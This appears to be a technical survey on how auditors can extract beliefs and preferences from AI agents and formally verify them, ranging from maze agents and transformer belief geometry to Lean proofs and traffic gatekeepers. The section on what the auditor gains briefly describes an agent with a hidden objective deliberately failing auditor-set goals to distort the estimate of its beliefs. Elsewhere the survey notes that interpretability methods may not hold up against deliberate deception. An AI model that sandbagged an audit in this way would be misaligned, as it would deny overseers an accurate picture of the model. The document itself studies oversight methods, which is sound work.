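The proof is a recipe for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens 90% of the time, and an auditor wants to know that number. The auditor gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: push the door ten times and have it open at most $r$ times, or push it ten times and have it open more than $r$ times. The robot has to commit to one of the two at the start, so its first action shows which it considers more likely to succeed. The auditor repeats this for each value of $r$:

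| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 9 |

An optimal robot switches at $r = 9$, as it would for any door that opens between 84% and 93% of the time, so the auditor learns the probability to within about nine points. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one point wide. A less competent robot makes the estimate less precise. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may still choose "more than 9", because that option's 0.35 probability is over half the alternative's 0.65, and it might switch only at $r = 10$.

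Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The extraction still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

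#### What the auditor gains

An auditor who watched the maze agent's choices couldn't separate its beliefs from its preferences. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by having the auditor set the goal. This works only if the agent pursues the goals it is given. An agent with a hidden objective could fail some of them on purpose, and the auditor would then estimate its beliefs incorrectly.

The theorem also establishes less about the inside of the agent than the paper's title suggests. An enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy all the conditions. An auditor could extract the door's probability from the table, even though no entry stands for that probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

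The recipe recovers the door's real behaviour, to within the error bound. An auditor may be more interested in the agent's mistakes, such as the maze agent's trust in a broken cue. Richens and colleagues show that the same recipe recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to establish whether the agent has one.

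They also prove that nobody can extract even a rough transition probability from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. The maze agent plans one step ahead and has one fixed set of preferences, so the theorem does not guarantee that it has a world model, although it has one that anyone can read in its tables.

Richens and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can't observe the state directly, which is the usual case in active inference. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend their result to that case.

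### The geometry of beliefs in a transformer

Even if an agent is guaranteed to contain the information, an inspector still has to find it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted what beliefs should look like inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and then searched for them. A transformer passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a series of layers that each add to those numbers.

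Their main experiment uses a process with three hidden states that produces a string of the letters A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces a letter. State 1 produces A 85% of the time and each other letter 7.5% of the time, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. In active inference terms, the transition probabilities are a B table and the letter probabilities are an A table, for a world without actions.

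An ideal observer who knows the numbers would start with equal probabilities and apply Bayes' rule after each letter:

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near the first corner, and B and C do the same at the other two. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal.

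Shai and colleagues looked for the fractal as follows:

1. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers in its residual stream, to predict the next letter. It saw only letters and never the hidden states.
2. They gave it every possible sequence of up to ten letters and recorded the 64 numbers after the last layer.
3. For each sequence they calculated the ideal observer's belief.
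4. They fitted one linear formula that turns the 64 numbers into three probabilities.
5. They plotted the results in the triangle.

The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the formula to 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the formula doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of numbers.

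#### Beliefs or forecasts of the next letter

A less interesting explanation for this first result is that the network might store only its forecasts of the next letter, which are what training rewards. In this process, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same holds for the other letters. The forecasts therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, at a smaller size.

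Shai and colleagues ran a second experiment that separates beliefs about a process from forecasts of its next bit. The process produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit in each group is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but an observer has to remember the first bit to forecast the third. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about this process give the same forecast of the next bit.

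The transformer kept them apart. Distances between the ideal beliefs closely matched distances between their representations in the network ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect match), while distances between forecasts of the next bit matched poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). This is much better evidence for beliefs than the fractal was. But the researchers could read the beliefs only by combining the numbers from all the layers, so an inspector who checked one layer at a time would have missed them.

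#### Limits and follow-ups

Shai and colleagues found beliefs in the network but did not test whether it uses them or has a mechanism that carries out Bayes' rule. One could test this by changing the stored numbers. If the network uses its beliefs, raising the belief in state 1 of the three-state process from 0.333 to 0.85 should raise the forecast probability of A from 0.33 to 0.67. In the second process, changing the remembered first bit should change the forecast of the third bit but not of the second.

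The method also requires knowing the true hidden states, which the researchers knew because they had designed the process. The process is also small, with at most five hidden states and three letters. An ideal belief for natural language would involve more states than the residual stream has numbers, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

Shai and colleagues describe two projects from June 2024 that show how far the result might generalise. Keenan Pepper found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly, but the beliefs in his network weren't linear functions of its internal numbers. A network can therefore predict as well as possible and still fail this kind of inspection, so trained networks must pass it because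 of how they learn.

### What interpretability can establish about language models

Nobody can write down the ideal beliefs of a reader of English text, so researchers cannot check a language model's internal states against them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods these researchers use, which mostly belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. It describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

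#### Probes and interventions

The simplest method is to train a probe on the network's activations, as in the tests for deception that Seth and Sankarapu cite. Earlier researchers used probes to find parts of speech, sentence length and many other properties. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. A robot's activations might reveal the weather because its camera records the sky, even if the robot never uses that information to make decisions. Barez and colleagues therefore think it is still important to ask what follows from the presence of information, and they discuss control tasks and causal versions of probing.

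Changing a network's activations gives stronger evidence than only reading them. Richens and colleagues describe work in which researchers read the position of the pieces from the activations of networks that play board games. The researchers then changed those activations to represent a different position and checked whether the network's moves changed to match. The same test would settle what AXIOM's clusters mean, but Shai and colleagues did not run it in their own work.

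Richens and colleagues worry that the reasoning can be circular, because expecting sensible moves after such a change comes close to assuming that the network already has a causal model. This worry seems overstated when someone runs the experiment, since the network could have produced nonsense. Their stronger objection is that a trained probe makes it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both.

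#### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove that limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. By mid-2024 they had extracted features this way from models with billions of parameters.

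Barez and colleagues list several ways in which the dictionaries go wrong:

- Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other.
- A general feature can split. A small dictionary may have one feature for illness, where a larger one has separate features for infections and injuries.
- A specific feature can absorb part of a general one. The illness feature may then stay silent in a text about malaria because a malaria feature has taken over that case.
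- Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting points can contain different features.

Absorption is the most troubling of these for an auditor, because someone monitoring the illness feature would conclude that a conversation about malaria had nothing to do with illness. The disagreement between dictionaries is another case of the identifiability problem with learned hidden states.

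#### Evidence that something is absent

Researchers have also traced complete mechanisms for narrow tasks, including how small networks add numbers and how a language model identifies the indirect object in a sentence. As of late 2026, they can show that a language model contains a particular piece of information, that changing it affects the output in the cases they tried, and sometimes how a short calculation proceeds.

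Researchers can't show that interpretability methods have found everything. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness among the field's open problems, along with scale, generalisation to new inputs and resistance to deliberate deception. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and they consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

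Unlike a language model, an agent with hand-written tables can be audited completely. An auditor who looked for the maze agent's planted preference for the sound of a lock could read all four tables and the code, and then state that there was no other such preference. An auditor who has named ten thousand harmless features in a language model can't rule out that the next one matters. Probes for deception can catch most of the lies in a test set and still have this problem, because the test set contains only the kinds of lie that somebody thought of.

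### Language models as active inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already fit most of the theory. Leventov also defended the free-energy principle against Byrnes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An active inference agent has a generative model of its sensory input and adjusts it to reduce prediction error. A language model in training does the same with text.
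2. Text reflects the world, so a model that predicts text well has to model the world to some extent.
3. A language model's outputs affect the world. People follow its advice, publish its text and connect it to other software. Its outputs are therefore actions, like the active states of a Markov blanket.
4. Some of these effects return as new training text, so the model also perceives the results of its actions, though slowly.
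5. The main difference from a living agent is that this loop is slow and mostly open. If developers close it, language models should learn to change the world so that it matches their predictions.

They describe three ways the loop could close, each tighter than the last. A model's published outputs could end up in the next model's training data, developers could train later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from the responses to what it writes. They count web search, and training in which a model's actions affect its reward, as minimal versions of the loop.

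The comparison is partly useful, since it suggests why language models state falsehoods confidently. The model learns from fragments of text by millions of writers, real and fictional, with no fixed place or time of its own, so it has to treat many possible worlds as equally plausible. When in use, the model also receives its own earlier output as input, with nothing built in to mark which words were its own. Kulveit and colleagues propose giving training documents a more orderly context and marking the model's output as its own.

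#### Whether a closed loop creates a goal

The fifth step is the weakest. Unlike an active inference agent's program, ordinary training on text never scores actions by their expected results. It adjusts the model to fit the text the model receives, and does not reward the model for having made that text easier to predict.

Suppose that 60% of the sentences on some topic contain the word "left" and the rest contain "right". A language model learns these proportions, and people publish its output until half of all the text on the topic comes from the model. If the model writes "left" 60% of the time, the proportions stay the same. If it always writes the more common word, the share of "left" rises to 80%, and the average prediction error of the next model trained on this text falls from 0.67 to 0.50 nats. The change comes from a rule for choosing words, and no part of the system compares possible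 futures, so describing the system as an agent that reshaped its world to make it predictable is again an as-if description.

A drive to change the world could still develop, for example if developers favoured, in each generation, models whose outputs make later training easier. Kulveit and colleagues also require that successive models be similar enough to identify with one another. Establishing either route would take evidence about a particular training process, and the existence of a loop isn't enough.

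A second gap concerns preferences. Kulveit says in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active inference system with no added preferences would mainly try to make its surroundings more predictable. He says living things avoid this because evolution fixed some of their predictions, such as normal body temperature, and they act to make those predictions true. *Predictive Minds* doesn't identify anything in a language model that plays the part of these fixed predictions. Developers do give a model a goal when they train it with rewards, but that goal comes from the reward, not from prediction error.

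The comparison changes little for an inspector even if all five steps are right, because it would show that a language model has something corresponding to the C table but not where to find it among billions of weights.

### Where an inspector would look

Active inference agents are not the only ones with beliefs. Small transformers acquire them from prediction alone, and any sufficiently competent agent must encode how its world behaves. The designs differ more in how easily their preferences can be read. A hand-written active inference agent stores its preferences in its C table. In deep reinforcement learning, the designer's reward is usually easy to read, but the trained agent may have learned to pursue something else that correlated with reward during training.

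| | Hand-written active inference agent | AXIOM-style agent | Deep reinforcement learning with a learned world model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where beliefs are | Probabilities of named states, and the A, B and D tables | Slots for objects, and learned types and motions | A learned vector, and the network that predicts how it changes | Activations, possibly spread over several layers, and weights |
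| Where preferences are | The C table | Learned clusters that predict the game's reward | The designer's reward, and networks trained on it | No known location |
| How an inspector finds beliefs | Reads the tables | Reads positions directly and works out types and motions from examples | Fits probes to known states, or offers choices between goals if the agent accepts them | Fits probes or sparse autoencoders |
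| How an inspector finds preferences | Reads C together with the formula for $G$ | Looks for clusters that predict gains or losses | Reads the reward, then watches what the trained agent seeks | Tests behaviour, and probes for objectives already suspected |
| How an inspector tests the finding | Recalculates a logged decision and compares the tables with the world | Changes a cluster and checks whether the moves change to match | Compares predictions with real outcomes, and changes the vector to see whether the actions follow | Changes activations and checks the output on new inputs |

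## What can be formally verified

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, while a formal proof covers every case its assumptions allow. When people call an agent "verified", though, they may have proved any of four things:

| What the proof covers | Example of a property | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The theory's equations | Free energy is never lower than surprise | The program may not follow the equations |
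| The program | Stored beliefs match Bayes' rule to six decimal places | The agent may choose badly from correct beliefs |
| The agent's decisions | The maze agent never enters an arm while less than 90% confident of finding food there | The confidence may be misplaced |
| The agent together with its world | The maze agent gets a shock in at most 10% of trials | The description of the world may be wrong |

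### A machine-checked proof about free energy

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) uses Lean to check a proof about equations. Lean is proof-assistant software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a definition, an earlier result or a stated assumption.

Their subject is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the family of world models that includes LeJEPA. A JEPA turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to predict the next embedding. A second term in the training objective, the regulariser, stops the model from giving every observation the same embedding.

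The paper asks whether prediction error plus a regulariser amounts to a variational free energy. It writes free energy as

$$F^+ = D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p] - h(Z) + C$$

The prediction error stands in for the divergence, which is the complexity term. $h(Z)$ is the entropy of the embeddings, and $C$ is a constant. Nobody can calculate $h(Z)$ exactly for large embeddings, so each regulariser replaces it with an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the calculated free energy is too high, and any lower limit on $F^+$ still holds. If the estimate is too high, the calculated free energy is too low and can fall below that limit.

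VICReg, an older regulariser, can overestimate the entropy of embeddings. It gives the same score to a Gaussian cloud of embeddings and to a uniformly filled cube with the same variance in each direction, although the cube's entropy is 0.18 nats lower per dimension. For an embedding of 192 numbers, the error is about 34 nats. SIGReg, the regulariser in LeJEPA, tests whether the embeddings look Gaussian along many random directions and penalises any difference. If it succeeds completely, the entropy has a known value and the error is zero.

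The Lean files contain 37 theorems and lemmas, with no gaps between assumptions and conclusions. What they establish varies:

| Status | Results |
|---|---|
| Proved outright | For Gaussian beliefs with fixed variances, the prediction with the lowest divergence is the one with the lowest squared error. An entropy estimate that is off by some amount changes the free energy by the same amount. Prediction errors stay within a stated limit as they build up when the model plans from its own predictions. |
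| Proved from named assumptions | SIGReg removes the entropy error. The training objective then equals $F^+$ and stays above the surprise. A similar result holds over several steps. |
| Accepted as an axiom | Hadamard's inequality, a standard result about the determinants of matrices. |
| Left out | How fast the entropy error shrinks with more data, and the full bound on the gap between the planning score and the complexity term when the model plans from its own predictions. |

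Arnez and Gomez-Villa attach each named assumption to the theorem that needs it, so a reader can see which assumptions each result depends on. These include that SIGReg succeeds completely, that $F^+$ is an upper bound on surprise, and that some textbook facts about entropy hold.

The checking exposed one mistake in an earlier draft, where the definition of the training objective's free energy differed by a constant from the one in the appendix. A constant doesn't affect training, because it shifts every possible network's score equally, but it matters for a bound, because adding or removing it can move a quantity from above the surprise to below it. The definition was corrected, and Lean checked the size of the difference.

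Lean can't check whether an assumption is true, and the assumption that the objective bounds surprise looks wrong. The paper's $F^+$ is the usual free energy plus $\ln p(x)$. The usual free energy is at least $-\ln p(x)$, so $F^+$ is only guaranteed to be at least 0. For a fair coin and an embedding that records exactly how it landed, the complexity and the information are both $\ln 2$, so $F^+$ is 0, but the surprise is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The claim about surprise therefore needs a repair, but the comparison between regularisers can still hold, because it depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

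Even with the repair, the result would apply to a training objective and wouldn't cover what a trained agent does. The paper leaves experiments to later work.

### From equations to a program

A program can violate a property that its equations satisfy, because computers round numbers. After one cue reading, the maze agent's equations give a belief of exactly 0.9. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.89999998, so a program that stored beliefs in that format would enter an arm while slightly less than 90% confident. With 64-bit numbers, the same code would satisfy the property because the nearest value is slightly above 0.9. A sensible specification would allow a small tolerance.

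*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) recommends checking the actual program where possible. For Java programs, it suggests Java PathFinder, which runs the program in a modified environment and works through every path it could take. Checking the program itself avoids the risk that a simplified model misrepresents it, but is typically much slower than checking a model.

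### Every decision of the maze agent

Model checking explores every state that a system can reach and tests a property in each of them. The maze agent is small enough to check by hand, if its tables stay fixed and it always takes the action with the lowest score. Before it enters an arm, it can reach only three beliefs:

| Situation | Belief that the food is on the left | Action | Confidence in the chosen arm |
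|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | Read the cue | |
| The cue has read "left" | 0.9 | Enter the left arm | 0.9 |
| The cue has read "right" | 0.1 | Enter the right arm | 0.9 |

The agent has to stay in whichever arm it enters, so the table covers every choice it can make. The agent therefore never enters an arm while less than 90% confident of finding food there, whatever the cue shows.

This property is fragile. Entering an arm and reading the cue score equally when the agent is about 61% confident, so above that its decision rule would select an arm. The property holds only because no cue reading leaves the agent with a confidence between 61% and 90%. Changing the initial belief from 0.5 to 0.62 would make the agent enter the left arm without reading the cue.

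Learning also breaks the property. If the agent updates its tally of cue readings, one wrong reading changes the tally from nine correct out of ten to nine out of eleven. On the next trial, the agent reads the cue and enters an arm with only 82% confidence. Keeping the guarantee requires freezing the tables, repeating the check after every update, or adding a rule that forbids entering an arm below 90% confidence.

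### The same proof with a worse cue

If the real cue is right only 60% of the time but the A table still lists it as 90% reliable, the proof does not change. The agent still reads the cue, becomes 90% confident and enters the arm, but it gets a shock in 40% of trials instead of 10%.

Correcting the A table makes the result stranger:

| Reliability in the A table | Real reliability | Confidence on entering | Passes the 90% check? | Real chance of a shock |
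|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.4 |

The agents in the last two rows behave identically in the maze. Each reads the cue once and enters the arm it points to. Both run the same risk, but only the agent with the false model passes the check, not the one with the true model. A regulator who required only high stated confidence would therefore favor the agent with the false model.

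Dennis and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. They study systems in which a decision-making program replaces a human pilot or operator while separate software handles the steering. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, they prove that the agent never believes its choice leads to something bad:

$$\square\,\neg\,\text{bad} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \square\, B\,\neg\,\text{bad}$$

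Here $\square$ means "at all future moments", $\neg$ means "not" and $B$ means "the agent believes". They state that the resulting guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects, because a proof about the real world needs a model of the world, and assumptions buried in such a model are hard for users to find.

In their method, the model checker feeds the agent every possible combination of inputs, so the first proof needs no assumptions about how the world behaves. They then add assumptions about the world as separate, visible statements. In the maze, the checker proves that the agent always enters the arm that the cue points to. Adding the assumption that the cue is right at least 90% of the time on each side limits the chance of a shock to at most 10%. If the cue turns out to be only 60% reliable, the first result still holds and everyone can see which assumption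 failed.

The method was developed for agents whose programs contain explicit sets of beliefs, goals and plans. It extends readily to active inference agents because they also have explicit beliefs, but these agents' beliefs are probabilities and can take many more values.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a guarantee about outcomes. Its approach has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable results, and a verifier that provides a proof or a numerical bound. In the maze, the specification could be "a shock in at most 10% of trials". A verifier using a world model with a 60% cue would calculate a 40% chance of a shock and reject the agent.

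The guarantee is only as good as the world model, which the paper grades by how much safety it could provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned model that produces causal models, which people can test against their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
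| 4 | Models that somebody has formally verified against the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Hand-written A and B tables could reach level 3 if experts audited them against the real maze. The neural network in a deep active inference agent would probably be at level 1. The paper places manually built models at level 4 or 5. That seems too generous, because a designer can type 0.9 into a table without testing the cue.

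A verifier that used the agent's own tables as its world model would reproduce any errors in them. With the false A table, it would calculate a 10% chance of a shock and approve the agent, so it needs separate evidence of how reliable the cue is.

That evidence usually gives a range. If the cue is right in 90 of 100 test readings, its true reliability is above 83% with 95% confidence. The verifier can then show, with the same confidence, that the chance of a shock is below 17%, as long as the cue is equally reliable on both sides and its reliability doesn't change after the test. This bound is weaker than 10%, but the test readings support it.

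*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests representing human behaviour as a list of possible actions without probabilities. This makes the world model easier to trust but the guarantee harder to obtain. If we treated the cue that way, it could show anything in any trial, and the agent could be sure of avoiding shocks only by staying out of both arms.

A verifier can provide a guarantee about an opaque system by checking its outputs against a good world model. A readable active inference agent may be easier to verify, but designers still need to supply the verifier's world model, even though the agent has its own.

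### The cost of checking every case

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences to score. A computer that scored a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. There are even more plans if later actions can depend on observations. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are eight fixed sequences of three actions but 128 such plans.

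Finding the best plan under partial observation is PSPACE-hard even for a limited number of steps, so there is probably no general method that stays fast as the problem grows. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability, meaning that no program can answer this correctly for every model.

Those results are about finding the best plan in any possible model. A checker for one agent only has to apply that agent's decision rule to each belief the agent can reach, and sometimes there are few of these. For example, if we lower the maze agent's log preference for a shock from −4 to −40, it enters an arm only when the readings for that arm outnumber the others by two. If the cue keeps alternating between "left" and "right", the agent can go on reading forever, so there are infinitely many possible histories. But only five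 beliefs occur before it enters an arm: about 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. A model checker can quickly check all five and prove that the agent never enters an arm while less than 98% confident.

If we change the maze so that the food has a 5% chance of switching sides between readings, an alternating cue produces a new belief every time. The checker can no longer list every belief, so it has to check whole ranges of them. For this cautious agent, we can solve for the confidence level at which an arm and the cue have equal scores, which is about 95%. One inequality then covers every belief below that level. In a model with hundreds of interacting states, finding such an inequality may be as hard as the original problem.

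Pruning plans, or sampling only a few of them, makes the agent faster. But a proof about the plan with the lowest expected free energy then no longer applies, because the agent may never score that plan.

### Limits built into planning

A designer who can't check every case can put a limit into the agent's planning. This is the idea behind the chance constraint, which allows a bad outcome only with some small probability $\epsilon$. Active inference had no standard way to include one until van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, added the condition

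$$\int_{\mathcal{S}} q(x)\,dx \ge 1-\epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe states and $q(x)$ is the agent's belief about a future state. The planner works as follows:

1. It predicts a future state under the current plan and adds up the probability outside the safe set.
2. If the total is more than $\epsilon$, it rescales the belief so that exactly $\epsilon$ lies outside.
3. It replaces the rescaled belief, which has a sudden jump at the edge of the safe set, with a Gaussian. This can move some probability back outside, so it repeats the correction until the total is close enough to $\epsilon$.
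4. It adjusts the plan to fit the corrected belief, and repeats the whole process until the plan stops changing.

The method was tested on a simulated drone that had to stay above a height of 1 in a random vertical wind, with $\epsilon$ set to 1%. For comparison, a second agent had an ordinary preference, a Gaussian centred on a height of 2 with about 1% of its probability below 1. Each agent flew 10,000 times, with a downward draught partway through.

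The constrained agent mostly kept its rate of violations below 1%, while the agent with the preference repeatedly exceeded that limit. This is because the wind has a variance of 0.2, so an agent that aims for a height of 2 ends up below 1 about 1.3% of the time. To bring this down to 1%, it has to aim for about 2.04. A designer could have made that small correction by hand, but the constraint makes it automatic. Another advantage is that the constrained agent leaves the drone alone when it is high enough, while the other agent pushes it back down towards 2.

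The constraint applies to the agent's belief, so it has the same weakness as the proof about the maze. In the simulation, the agent observed its height directly and knew the true average and variance of the wind. If the real variance were 0.4 but the agent's model still used 0.2, a drone aiming for a height of 2.04 would fall below the limit about 5% of the time, while the agent would calculate a risk of 1%.

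The planner also minimised a simpler free energy with no information-gain term, so the experiment couldn't show risks that an information-seeking agent might take.

### A free-energy measure of risk in simulated traffic

In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use a separate program, the gatekeeper, to check the agent. The gatekeeper simulates what could happen under the agent's current policy and adds up the expected free energy of those futures according to the preferences of the people affected. It intervenes if the total is too high. The agent doesn't have access to these preferences, which is meant to make them harder to exploit.

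A designer has to choose the sign of the information term. Expected free energy rewards futures in which the agent would learn a lot, which suits exploration. Where safety matters most, Walters and colleagues suggest a related formula that treats the same term as a penalty, because the agent can't predict those futures well.

The experiment used a simple highway simulator with 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic, and the other twelve could drive in an aggressive "Hotshot" style or a "Defensive" one. The loss combined crashes, deviation from a target speed, and driving too close to other cars, especially when closing in on them quickly. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 futures of ten steps each and averaged its risk with that of nearby gatekeepers. It switched its car to Defensive when the risk rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8.

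Walters and colleagues ran each set-up in 1,200 simulated worlds for up to 80 steps:

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| All twelve cars always Hotshot | The most speed reward, but substantially more crashes than Defensive |
| Gatekeepers on four cars, the rest Hotshot | Slightly but measurably fewer crashes than all Hotshot |
| Gatekeepers on all twelve cars | Crashes close to all Defensive in the first half of the run, but not later. Around step 25, a much lower loss than either fixed style |
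| All twelve cars always Defensive | Good at avoiding crashes, though some still happened |

The paper plots the crashes as curves but gives no rates in its text, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The result suggests that switching between the two styles can combine some of the speed of one with some of the safety of the other.

The experiment with simulated cars is weak evidence for free energy as a measure of risk. The cars could observe everything, so the researchers dropped the information term. They acknowledge that this left ordinary expected utility, with later steps counting for less. The experiment therefore tested a threshold on expected loss. It also assumed that the gatekeeper's description of traffic was accurate, the assumption most likely to fail on a real road.

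The gatekeeper provides an estimate, not a proof. If a crash has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten steps, 128 simulated futures will contain no crash about 28% of the time. The penalty for driving too close gives some earlier warning. Still, the researchers picked the threshold of 2 by judgement, and no calculation connects it to an acceptable number of crashes.

### Neural-network policies

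Researchers face many of the same problems when they verify neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews three approaches. The first is to train a policy and then verify it, which works poorly if the goals or surroundings keep changing. The second is shielding, which uses a formal safety model to restrict the agent's actions. The third is to train a second network to act as a certificate that the first one behaves safely. According to Delgrange, shields and certificates need an accurate safety model or full knowledge of how the environment works, or else they don't scale to large problems.

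Reactive synthesis constructs a policy that satisfies a logical specification, instead of training one. It needs an explicit, finite model of the environment and may have to explore a huge number of states. These are also the conditions under which we could check the maze agent.

Active inference has a clear advantage for properties that refer to the agent's beliefs. Checking a property such as "never enter an arm while less than 90% confident" requires a number inside the agent that represents its confidence. A hand-written active inference agent has one, but for a neural policy, somebody would first have to find the belief in its activations and show that the policy uses it. Properties that mention only inputs and actions, such as "never enter an arm before reading the cue", can be stated for both kinds of agent. For these, an active inference agent has an advantage only if its program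 is simpler to analyse.

That advantage mostly disappears when an active inference agent learns its world model as a neural network. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors can carry through into decisions. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Such a model could predict the robot's past journeys almost perfectly and still be wrong about the shortcut, where a collision is likely.

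As a remedy, Delgrange proposes that the agent estimate how reliable its model is in each region, and that a verifier treat poorly explored routes as uncertified. An active inference agent that keeps probabilities over its model's parameters already has some of the numbers needed for this. They would help only if the agent's uncertainty is high where its model is wrong, and the maze agent with the bad cue shows that a fixed table can be wrong while the agent has no uncertainty about it.

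### Verified active inference agents

A brief search of research preprints found no case of anyone running a model checker on an active inference agent. Unpublished or less visible examples may exist.

The closest proposal is *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024), an extended abstract from the VERSES Research Lab. It uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, to describe agents whose available actions and observations depend on their situation. For example, a person receives different sensory data with their eyes closed than with them open. Policies then have types, as data do in many programming languages, so a computer can reject a policy whose parts don't fit. In the maze, this could rule out a plan to enter an arm and then read the cue.

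This type checking would catch badly formed plans, but not dangerous plans that are well formed. Smithe also proposes writing goals as logical statements and letting an agent pursue a goal only after somebody has certified it as safe within some bounds. In the abstract, Smithe describes all of this as work in progress and reports no verified agent.

A first example could be simple. Delgrange mentions PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and Storm, a model checker that can analyse them. Somebody could translate a small maze agent into PRISM, enter the cue's real reliability separately from the value in the A table, and use Storm to calculate the chance of a shock for a range of values. Showing that the translation matches the agent's code would be harder and more useful.

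## How predictable the design makes an agent

If we prove that an agent never takes one forbidden action, we still don't know which of the permitted actions it will take. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) argue that active inference makes this easy to work out. Their argument has three steps:

1. An active inference agent consists of a prediction model, which gives the likely results of each action, and a preference model, which gives the results it prefers.
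2. Every such agent turns the two models into actions by the same rule: the lower a plan's expected free energy, the more probable the plan.
3. So two agents that behave differently must differ in one of the models, and anyone who has both models can predict what the agent will do.

They write that "all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in world model" and call active inference a recipe for safe decision-making. On this view, if an agent surprises its overseer, the overseer must have misread or overlooked an entry in one of the models.

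The maze agent seems to support them, since anyone with its four tables can calculate its moves in a few minutes. But the calculation also depends on three choices that aren't in the tables: a particular formula for expected free energy, a horizon of one step, and a rule that always picks the move with the lowest score. Changing any of these can change what the agent does.

### Several formulas with one name

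The maze agent's formula combines expected log preference with expected information gain. Many papers write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity instead. Risk is how far the agent's predicted results diverge from its preferred results. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. In the maze, the cue has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats because it is wrong 10% of the time, and the arms have none.

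A designer can measure risk over observations or over hidden states. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) work out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* how the two are related:

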